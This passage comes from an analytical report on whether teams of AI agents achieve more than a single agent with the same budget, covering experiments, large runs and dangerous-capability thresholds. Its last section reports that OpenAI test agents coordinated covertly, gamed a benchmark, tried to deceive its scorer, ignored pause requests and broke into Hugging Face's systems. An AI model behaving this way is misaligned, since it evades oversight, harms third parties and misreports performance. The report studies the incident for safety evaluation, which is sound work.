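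Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the model still limits what anyone can do with it, since many of the most impressive systems were built on the most advanced models. They reply that improvements outside the model still let more people achieve dangerous results. The arithmetic of repeated attempts supports both points. If each copy of a model has a 2% chance of success, at least one of two hundred copies will almost certainly succeed, but if the model has no chance of passing some step, every copy will fail there.

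### Four sources of apparent group ability

The simplest way for a group to outperform a single agent is to make more attempts, as in the first worked example. There is no collective gain if one agent has the budget to make the same attempts one after another.

Division of labour mostly saves time. Three agents can read three parts of a large program at once, but one agent could read them one after another. Dividing the work adds ability only when a lone agent would lose track of the whole. Even then, good notes might let it keep track, so a fair single-agent baseline would allow them.

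A group can also combine different skills or kinds of access. Lorge and Solomon describe a two-stage problem in which some people can solve only the first stage and others only the second. A group with both kinds of people can solve the whole problem even if no member could do so alone. They supposed that 15% of people can solve both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. Groups of four would then succeed 61% of the time, close to the 60% observed on the river-crossing puzzle. Lorge and Solomon chose some of these percentages to fit the result, so the match shows only that pooled skills are a plausible explanation.

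In this case, a lone member could not solve the missing stage even with a larger budget. Copies of one model start with the same skills, so any such difference between them must come from extra training, instructions, tools or access. If one agent has a password and another has a map of the network, an evaluator can compare the pair with a single agent that has both, to measure the collective gain, if any, from cooperation. The evaluator can also compare the pair with an agent that has only the password, to see what the owner risks by letting the two communicate. That comparison may matter more to a company that gave its agents separate access so that none could act alone.

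Finally, members can share discoveries. One agent's result lets the others start further along and avoid dead ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that became more capable by using methods other agents had posted on a message board. But agents that all copy the same idea stop exploring others. Park and colleagues represent this by treating the team as fewer independent searchers.

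### When a group's capability is really speed

The second worked example is about shared discoveries. A task has five steps, and an agent passes each with probability 0.1 per try. An agent with one try per step completes the task with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If 200 agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one finishes is about 0.2%.

Now the agents share each solved step. All 200 try the first step, and the chance that every one fails is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. An agent that succeeds posts its solution, and everyone moves on to the next step. After five rounds, or 1,000 tries, the group has almost certainly finished. The isolated agents also had at most 1,000 tries, so sharing alone raised the success rate from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

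A single agent that keeps its progress and may make 1,000 tries also nearly always succeeds, because it needs five successes and can expect a hundred. The collective gain is therefore practically zero, even though the capability seems to belong to the group. The group only saves time: if each try takes an hour, it finishes in five hours, while the single agent needs about 50 on average. Two hundred agents are only ten times as fast because most of their effort is redundant, with about 20 of them solving each step at the same time.

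The table shows the chance of finishing by various deadlines, at one try per hour. The single agent and the isolated agents keep their own progress.

| Deadline | One agent | 200 isolated agents | 200 agents sharing solved steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.001% | 0.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 hours | 0.2% | 28% | Nearly 100% |
| 24 hours | 8.5% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 hours | 98% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

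Sharing helps a great deal in the first few hours, but the isolated agents catch up by the end of the day. The advantage would last much longer if the steps were harder. If each try had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a single agent would need about 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months. The sharing group would need about 28 hours and only around 10% more tries in total.

Park and colleagues have a general version of this model. Let X_ij be the time that agent i needs for stage j. Isolated agents finish when the fastest of them has completed every stage, whereas a sharing team needs only the fastest time at each stage:

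isolated agents: minimum over i of (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

sharing team: (minimum of X_i1) + (minimum of X_i2) + … + (minimum of X_im)

The second total is never larger than the first. If there is only one stage, the two are equal and sharing has no advantage. When discoveries arrive at a constant rate, k agents finish on average in 1/k of the time that one agent needs, so one agent allowed to run k times as long would do as well as the team. In this model, too, the collective gain is zero and the team's only advantage is speed.

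Real agents can depart from the model because their attempts are not independent. An agent may keep repeating a bad idea, and another agent with a different idea could help it make progress again. This would be a real collective gain. Park and colleagues report signs of one in two games, where teams beat a single agent that had the whole team's budget.

If a group's advantage is only speed, an evaluator could find the dangerous capability by testing one agent for long enough. Few evaluators can wait seven months, so running a group for a day may be the practical way to learn what one agent could eventually do.

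Speed makes a group more dangerous when someone could otherwise stop the harm in time. In the worked example, if defenders notice an intrusion and close the hole within 24 hours, one agent succeeds 8.5% of the time and the sharing group almost always succeeds. Speed also matters if a stolen password is about to expire, or if staff have 30 minutes to check an alert, as under OpenAI's internal rules. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues more broadly that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Speed matters less when nobody is watching and there is no deadline. Someone secretly designing a weapon might let one agent work for months, although a faster result would leave the police less time to find out. Evaluators should therefore give the single agent and the group equal time when testing cyberattacks on defended systems, and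 equal computing when the attacker can wait.

### Hard cases

*AGIs as collectives*, a 2020 forum essay, treats cooperating copies of one model as many individuals rather than a single AI. It argues that even if developers train only one generally capable AI, they will want to copy it and let the copies share what they learn. One commenter doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and suggested imagining that someone cuts every cable between two sets of computers. If both sides would still pursue goals, the commenter would count at least two AIs. Collective gain can be measured without deciding how many AIs there are, because it compares running copies. Two hundred connected copies have a collective gain if they do better than one copy with the same total budget.

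Copies that run one after another are harder to classify. In AgentDiscover, an agent records its attempts in a database and stops when it stalls or when its context becomes too long to reread efficiently. A fresh copy then takes over. This could count as one agent with a good memory or as a group working in turns. The fresh copy doesn't inherit its predecessor's fixed ideas, which is one of the benefits people expect from a group. But only one copy runs at a time, and anyone who wanted the most from a single agent would probably use such a method, so it belongs in the single-agent baseline. Leaving it out would overstate the advantage of groups by comparing them with a poorly equipped single agent.

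When a strong model has weak helpers, the baseline is the strong model working alone with the whole budget, not the average member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, use the term *strong synergy* for a team that does at least as well as its best member and *weak synergy* for one that only beats the average. They measure any shortfall as a share of the best member's score. If the best member scores 80% and the team 60%, the gap is 20/80, or 25%. They found such gaps even when they told the team who its expert was, because members compromised between the expert's view and the others' instead of following the expert. The expert worked alone without the rest of the team's budget, so giving it that budget could widen the gap.

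Weak helpers can still be worth having if they are cheap enough to do routine work while the strong model handles the hard parts. Their value then depends on whether the evaluator compares systems at equal spending or equal token use. Evaluators can also study a mixed team by swapping its members. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) replaces one agent in a simulated software company with a weaker one to show how much the result depends on that agent's role.

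A human team using agents has no natural token budget, so an evaluator has to match on money or time, including the people's pay or hours. The team also needs two baselines, the people without AI and the AI without people. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second finding comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the analysis cannot show that this was the cause. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also found no improvement over a single agent when simulated people joined the work. But *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that AI helped people even on questions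 it could not answer alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

Many thresholds for weapons, including Anthropic's, use only the first baseline, which is what people could do without the model. A team of people and AI could reach such a threshold even if the AI would do better alone, making the team's collective gain negative.

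## What experiments show about groups and single agents

At roughly equal budgets, groups of AI agents do about as well as single agents on average, but the results differ greatly between tasks. In the largest controlled comparison, groups scored nearly twice as high as a single agent in financial analysis and more than a third lower in a planning game. That comparison used small groups and small budgets. The runs that made agent teams famous in 2026 used hundreds or thousands of agents, but their public accounts don't include a matched baseline (one agent with the group's whole budget), so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from agents working together.

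### Small groups on six tests

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group, with the same prompts and tools in every arrangement. In the first and simplest kind, isolated copies each produced an answer and a final step combined the answers. In the second, an orchestrator divided the work among agents and checked their results. In the third, agents debated as peers until they reached a consensus. The fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between workers. The main comparison used up to four agents at a time. One model went out of service before the last two tests, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test.

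The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

| Test | Single agent | Isolated copies | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web search | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial questions are easy to split into parts. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough. In a group, one agent researched regulatory news, another filings and a third the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each action depended on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting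 the item. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second (although every agent could already see it) and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used computing that the agents needed for reasoning.

In relative terms, groups scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average across all the tests, with results ranging from 81% higher to 70% lower. In collective gain, which counts percentage points, the orchestrated group's results ranged from a gain of 28 points to a loss of 29. Small differences in the table mean little, especially for software bugs and command-line work, where each combination had only 20 tasks and a typical margin of error of 20 points either way.

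Kim and colleagues seem to have only partly matched the single-agent baseline to the groups. They write in one place that they matched the maximum number of reasoning rounds and in others that they matched reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt. Yet in their summary figures, single agents have about three times as many successes per token as orchestrated groups, although the two succeeded about equally often. This would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. The matched total may have left out some of the tokens that agents used for messages. In that case, the groups had more computing than the single agents, and the true collective gain is lower than reported.

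The size of the token budget may matter more. An attempt of 4,800 tokens contains a few pages of reasoning, whereas OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra ran for many hours. Communication takes a fixed number of tokens, which uses up nearly all of a small budget. Park and colleagues' teams also needed larger budgets before communication helped, so the losses in the table might shrink or reverse in longer runs.

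The poor results of the isolated copies also may not apply to other setups. Each copy had only part of the budget, and the final step joined the answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Someone running two hundred copies to find a working exploit would keep the one that works and discard the rest, which could do far better than the arrangement in the table.

### How errors spread

An error spreads when one agent takes another's mistake as fact and builds on it. Kim and colleagues estimate that isolated copies amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated groups 4.4 times, but these figures measure the extra computation that results from failures between agents, as estimated from records of the agents' work. The corresponding factors for failed tasks are only about 1.1 to 1.3. In the summary figures, for example, isolated copies failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a factor of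 about 1.2. The computation measure also had no significant effect on success by itself once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups.

Checking does seem to catch some mistakes. Agents overlooked earlier information at a rate of 16% to 25% in the baseline runs, 11% in groups where peers debated, and 8% in groups with an orchestrator. But coordination also introduces errors that a single agent can't make, such as misreading a message or taking on another agent's job. These occurred at a rate of about 2% with an orchestrator and 3% among peers. The rate was 12% in the hybrid groups, which had the most complicated rules for who talked to whom.

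### Whether bigger groups and better models help

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that groups help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. If reliable, this rule would matter for capability thresholds, because groups would help most with abilities that a model has only some of the time. The rule fits 94% of the 16 model-test pairs in software and command-line work, but it fits the other tests less well. In office tasks, agents that debated as peers scored 66%, compared with 63% for single agents, although the rule predicts that the group would do worse.

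The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than it first appears. The 260 results come from only six tests, and results from the same test are not independent. Once the researchers allow for this, the term for the rule in their model is no longer statistically significant. The less surprising finding, that groups do well on the tasks a single agent does well on, still holds.

In a separate experiment, they increased the size of groups to nine agents. Groups using the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and debating groups using Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. They also fitted a formula for the number of turns that n agents take together:

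turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling a large group therefore more than triples its turns. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with a single agent's average of 7.2. A shared budget of 4,800 tokens would leave about 31 per turn, hardly enough for a sentence or two. The researchers conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own best result, which came with seven agents, and it depends on holding the budget fixed as the group grows. For the five hundred copies in the opening example, the formula would predict more than 120,000 turns, but data from such small groups can't support that prediction.

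*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a later study of agents that build web applications, also found a best group size, of about eight agents. It defines the best size as the one at which each agent uses the fewest tokens, but total token use continued to rise beyond that size. An agent might use few tokens because the group divided the work well or because it had little left to do. The measure is useful for planning costs, but it doesn't show whether eight agents can build anything that one can't.

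### Anthropic's research tool

The best-known result in favour of groups comes from Anthropic's 2025 account of its research tool, in which a lead agent divides a question among several subagents. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the group scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group succeeded by splitting up the list of companies, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

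This baseline was not matched for token use. Anthropic, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, said that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. A group would therefore use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. These are averages from general use, so the ratio on the internal test may have been different.

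Anthropic concluded that groups work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. Its evidence came from BrowseComp, a different test in which agents look for facts that are hard to find on the web. Token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The 80% figure describes how scores varied among BrowseComp runs, and token use could also go along with other differences between those runs, so it doesn't show that tokens produced 80% of the group's advantage on the internal test. Still, the figure is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found on a related test, the web search in the table. They held budgets closer to equal, and the orchestrated groups scored the same as the single agents.

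A single agent may struggle to use four times as many tokens because it can lose track of a long search. If a group is the only practical way to use that many tokens, its advantage is real for a customer or an attacker, even if a single agent with good notes would have done as well. Anthropic also warned that groups were poorly suited to some tasks, particularly those in which all the agents needed the same context or depended heavily on one another's work. It gave the example of programming, which had fewer parts that agents could work on at the same time.

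### Paying in tokens to save time

If one agent could eventually do what a group does, the remaining question is how much more computing the group needs to do it faster. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who regards a group as another way to use more computing when a model runs. Ord estimated that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group could in theory finish in about half the time.

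Ord also estimates what happens as groups grow. Ten times as many agents are worth only three to five times as many tokens for a single agent. In other words, n agents working for a given time perform like one agent that works for

n^λ times as long, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Economists use a similar number, the "stepping on toes" parameter, for the loss when more people work on the same research. If λ were 1, adding agents would cause no such loss. At Ord's values, a hundred agents do as much as one agent working 9 to 25 times as long, and ten thousand do as much as one working 81 to 625 times as long. At equal total spending, the collective gain is therefore negative, and by a wide margin in large groups, although the group still saves an enormous amount of time. The figures for thousands of agents deserve little weight because the rate could change well before a group reaches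 that size.

The structure of the task sets a separate limit. Suppose a job consists of twelve steps that take an hour each. If every step depends on the one before, four agents need twelve hours, just as one agent does. If the steps are independent, four agents need three hours. In general, the time for n agents can't be shorter than the longest chain of dependent steps, or than the total work divided by n:

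time ≥ the larger of (longest chain) and (total work ÷ n)

In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates tasks of this kind. Each step becomes available only when the steps it builds on are finished, and a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever another agent runs out of work. Chai scores each run by the share of steps finished and by the value of the best step found. The distinction is useful for cyberattacks because a defender repairing a system needs to find most of its flaws, while an attacker may need only one useful flaw. The simulated agents are not language models and don't misread messages or copy each other's mistakes, so the results show what a task's structure permits but leave out much of what goes wrong in practice.

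### Runs with hundreds and thousands of agents

In 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Noah Smith's introduction to *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) notes that many people attribute the solution to a large group of agents, and VentureBeat put the number at 10,000. This is by far the strongest example of what a group has achieved. It is weaker evidence that a group does better than a single agent, because there is no comparable run in which one agent had the same model and the whole budget.

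Such a run would be hard to carry out because, at Ord's rate, one agent would need 81 to 625 days to match one day of work by 10,000 agents. The group might have succeeded because its members built on one another's ideas, or because the model was good enough for at least one of a great many attempts to succeed. VentureBeat also reported that OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding tool. If that data helped the group, it would also have helped a single agent with access to it.

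Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. A database search is easy to divide, since each agent can take different sequences. The copies spent almost 20,000 agent-hours in total, or more than two years of continuous work for one agent. If agents repeated some of one another's work, as Ord's estimate suggests, one agent might have needed only three weeks to three and a half months. One copy could therefore plausibly have made the same discovery, but much more slowly.

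How much the agents did by themselves is in dispute. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery essentially the same as an unpublished one that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company implied. Anthropic had told the New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

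If people told the agents where to look, the fair baseline is a single agent given the same directions, which might have needed only a small part of the database. The discovery would then be better evidence of what experts can do with many agents than of what the agents can do without expert guidance. In early October nobody yet knew the system's function, so it was too soon to judge the discovery's value.

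### Cyber tasks and other dangerous abilities

Researchers began comparing teams with single agents on hacking tasks in 2024. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois, described a team of GPT-4 agents in which a planner sent specialists to attack web software. On 15 real flaws, the team did up to 4.5 times as well as earlier agents working alone. The specialists had instructions and documents about particular kinds of flaw, so some of the improvement may have come from these materials rather than from teamwork. A matched baseline would have given a single agent the same documents and as many tokens as the team.

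GPT-4 is far behind current models, and the newer evidence is of mixed quality. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with subagents but has not published a single-agent baseline. Kim and colleagues used a command-line test that includes some security tasks, and groups with an orchestrator did worse than single agents on the test as a whole. They used models from 2025 and ran 20 tasks per combination. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents as a case of agents achieving more together than the sum of their parts. That may be true, but there was no comparison run to show what a single agent with the same time and access would have done.

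Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a defensive use of agents, a security audit of the company's own software, which has 512 source files and about 2.4 million tokens of code. An orchestrator chose a team of workers, each of which saw a limited part of the code, and the company compared the results with those of a single agent with a long context. It concluded that a group can outperform a single agent on both cost and output when the work is wide and easy to divide. This is plausible for reading source code, but the evidence is one comparison, run on its own code by a company with a product to promote, and the possible flaws listed may not all be real.

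Combining different models can also be dangerous. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people could misuse models together even when each was judged safe on its own.

### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Naam argues that adding agents mainly increases speed and does much less to increase intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. Like other inputs, agents working in parallel eventually bring diminishing returns, but Naam thinks that on hard problems the returns diminish unusually fast and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing them. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns could change.

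Naam's main comparison is between the measured gains from parallel agents and the gains that forecasters assume when they predict an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The measured gains are far smaller at 100 agents, and the gap becomes vast when he extends both curves to a billion. He scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten counts as one unit. This scaling shows how fast the gains fade but hides how large they were to begin with. A group that gains a lot from its first ten agents could be dangerous even if the next thousand add little.

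The controlled comparisons mostly support him. The average gain in Kim and colleagues' tests was close to zero, and groups of Gemini agents did worse beyond a certain size. Anthropic attributed its own result mainly to token use. Ord's estimate also implies diminishing returns, but adding agents would keep helping. A million agents would be worth one agent working 729 to 15,625 times as long. According to Clark, Ord had hoped to find a lower value of λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, but didn't.

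Naam and Ord can draw different concerns from similar evidence because they measure different things. Ord measures how much single-agent computing a group is equivalent to, while Naam measures how much harder a problem the group can solve. Even for one agent, extra computing brings diminishing returns in the difficulty of problems it can solve, so a group's computing equivalent may keep growing while that difficulty hardly rises. The task determines which measure matters. The equivalent of several hundred agent-years is plenty for a problem that a single agent would solve in ten years, but it doesn't help with a problem that the model could never solve.

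Naam also draws on his earlier finding that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only 60%. That works out at about 25% more experiments for each tenfold increase in tokens, a much worse return than Ord's. This is poor evidence about groups, though, because experiments need computer chips as well as agents, and a researcher might use the tokens to choose better experiments instead of running more.

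The Navier-Stokes solution is the hardest result for Naam to explain, since people had failed to solve the problem for generations. It doesn't refute him, because his claim is about repeated breakthroughs, and a better model may have contributed more than the number of copies. Smith makes a related point in his introduction to the essay, that the limits of groups may not matter much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly.

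Grouping agents might also bring larger gains as models improve. Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions to matter less as models become more capable, but think elaborate systems of agents and tools can bring increasing benefits. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he once expected that people would need to design organisations of agents carefully, much as they build a company, but now thinks AI can learn to do this itself. He bases this on his experience of using such products, without a measured baseline. His view is still a reason to be cautious about the 2025 experiments, in which people fixed the arrangements in advance and did not tune the prompts to each model.

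A group of agents also doesn't have to be superintelligent to cross a dangerous capability threshold. A group that only saves time can still cross one if it finishes an attack before defenders respond. Naam's own view that agents add a great deal of speed is compatible with that danger.

### What predicts a gain

A group is most likely to beat a single agent when the task can be divided into parts that agents can work on at the same time. This is the clearest difference between financial analysis and Minecraft in Kim and colleagues' tests, and it matters more than difficulty. Kim and colleagues rated the two tasks almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used features of the task, the model and the arrangement to predict which arrangement would do best, and were right for 87% of the combinations they had held back for testing. Their method was much worse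 at predicting scores, explaining only 37% of the variation, so an evaluator could use it to choose which groups to test but would still need to test them.

Groups also gain more when results are easy to check. Exploits are easy to check, and so are mathematical proofs, which experts or software can verify without finding them again. Results in biology are often harder to check. Anthropic's agents found a promising enzyme system in less than a day, but learning what it does takes longer. When checking is hard, extra agents may only produce a longer list of candidates for somebody else to examine.

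Varied skills should in principle help a group, because one member can supply a step that the others can't, but the evidence from mixing models is less encouraging. On the web-search test, mixed groups led by an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups using only the stronger model. Mixed groups of peers scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. With Anthropic's models, however, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when all were strong. Across all three companies' models, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. Mixing strong and weak general-purpose models may be a poor test of varied skills, because the weak models often have the same skills at a lower level. Agents with different tools, training or access could gain more from being mixed.

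Finally, the agents must be able to cooperate without using too much of their budget to do so. In Kim and colleagues' study, orchestrated groups took nearly four times as many turns as single agents, and hybrid groups took six times as many, with about the same average success. Beyond roughly four messages for every ten turns, more communication brought little improvement. A group that occasionally posts a confirmed finding will use less of its budget than one that discusses every step.

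These conditions suggest that large groups will help more with some dangerous tasks than with others. Searching a large codebase for flaws is easy to divide, and agents can confirm that a flaw is real by producing a working exploit. Breaking into one network step by step is harder to divide, although many agents can try different ways past each obstacle and share whatever works. Developing a biological weapon involves physical experiments that take time regardless of the number of agents, so a larger group may speed up the planning but not the laboratory work.

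## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorized attack by a collective of agents, and it remains the main real example of a dangerous group that nobody designed. Nobody has tested whether the group could do more than one agent with the same total budget. OpenAI's failures of monitoring, alignment and containment explain more of what happened than its decision to test the agents separately.

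### From a message board to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to persist at tasks and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran Sol itself. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do.

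The agents had no approved way to contact one another, but they shared an internal service for downloading software and found that they could leave messages there. Agents had already done this in training. In May, one left a note asking for a missing file, others found it, and a message board developed. OpenAI accidentally erased that board in early July when it rebuilt the service after an outage, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, an agent that had judged its task impossible started a new board with a request for help. More than 50 agents were posting on it within hours.

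The fullest account of the following days is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers used the internal model. The attackers ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before either company knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

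The agents already had the test's answers when they attacked Hugging Face, though early news coverage described the attack as an attempt to steal them. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They had also read the benchmark's published description and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. Most of their later work, including the attack, was an attempt to learn about this scorer and deceive it. OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

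Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, so the same test with smaller reasoning budgets might have produced a much smaller group, or none.

### How the agents organised themselves

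The board began as a workspace shared by peers, but orchestrators, agents that assign work to others, soon emerged. The most important had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed its notes to the newcomer, which began dividing the work among the other agents. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. The agents also developed personal mailboxes and rules for claiming a job or asking others to wait. They adopted digital signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

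Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. An evaluator who averaged the agents' scores would count each of these agents as a failure, even if the group had learned something from its experiment.

The agents wasted much of their work. They duplicated one another's projects, overwrote shared files and ignored requests to pause. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, received no reply and went ahead. The agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, but METR never saw them get the test to use these versions. By 13 July they had found no general way to deceive the scorer, and the break-in had helped them little. A large share of the runs ended at the same moment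 early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. It is therefore unclear what the group would have achieved with more time.

The group's inefficiency is less reassuring than it sounds, because the group still broke into another company despite failing at what it was trying to do. A cyber threshold is meant to prevent such break-ins.

### What the investigators could see

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They studied 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier message boards and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. They had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR estimates that these cover a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board that week, so the basic figures are probably sound.

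The interpretation is less certain. The researchers could not read that much text, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found errors in the agents' analysis and expects that others remain. It also warns that the analysis may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The researchers could not run the internal model, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the report notes any other removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents.

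### Whether the group could do more than one agent

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that pooling work and computing amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone", but it offers no single-agent control. A matched baseline would give one agent the combined budget of all 1,200, with the same tools and reduced safeguards. The claim is very likely true if it means only that the group did more than any one member could with its own share of the budget, but whether working as a group added anything beyond the larger budget is untested.

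OpenAI may already have the data for a partial test. It launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. The company could compare agents that found the board with agents that had the same task and budget but didn't find it. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had selected most of METR's transcripts by searching for agents that used the board. The comparison would be imperfect, since the agents that found the board may have been the most inclined to explore.

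METR states in its report's summary that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. It is more cautious in the body, where it says that even a very long-running agent of similar ability "likely" could not have reached them, and adds in a footnote that this is hard to know without more experiments. METR's best argument concerns experiments that ended the run of the agent doing them. Some agents left behind small programs that posted reports about the scorer to the board after the agents had submitted their work and shut down. A lone agent with one attempt could never read such a report, but one that could start again and keep its notes might read it on the next attempt, and a fair single-agent baseline allows that. According to OpenAI, the shared messages often began as one agent's notes to itself.

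Individual agents also appear to have been highly capable. One agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials on the internet and made the first breach the next morning. Another was then the first to run commands on the company's servers. OpenAI's technical report attributes the main chain of attack to a single agent, while METR attributes it to at least these two. Both had help, since the first was probably acting on another agent's request and the second built on earlier discoveries. Still, a few agents gained access before hundreds followed, so one agent with enough time might have managed the break-in.

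A lone agent would probably have been slower. The agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several of its computing clusters. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, about two days after the first breach. A lone agent that needed a week might have been shut out before it gained the same access, although one intruder would also have been harder to notice than several hundred.

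OpenAI notes that the agents did all this for "no improvement on evaluation score". That is weak evidence that the group lacked ability. The agents already had answers that the scorer would have accepted, so their later work could add little to the score.

### How OpenAI had classified the models

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyberattacks, one level below Critical. It has not published a classification for the internal model. The framework may not have required a classification, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model and only a few staff used it, for research. OpenAI's first model at the Critical level was Astra, which took no part in the attack.

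Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that some safety experts thought the attack itself showed that OpenAI had reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether the model qualified. The experts have a good case under the part of the threshold about new attack strategies, because the agents devised an attack that no person directed, and OpenAI's technical report describes the systems they broke into as "hardened", the same word its threshold uses. The case is weaker under the other part, which requires working exploits for many critical systems.

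Both parts refer to what a model can do, but this attack involved hundreds of agents. If one agent could have carried out the attack, the internal model was probably at or near the Critical level, and a long enough test of one copy should have revealed it. If the attack needed the group, OpenAI's wording leaves open whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### A missed capability or failed safeguards

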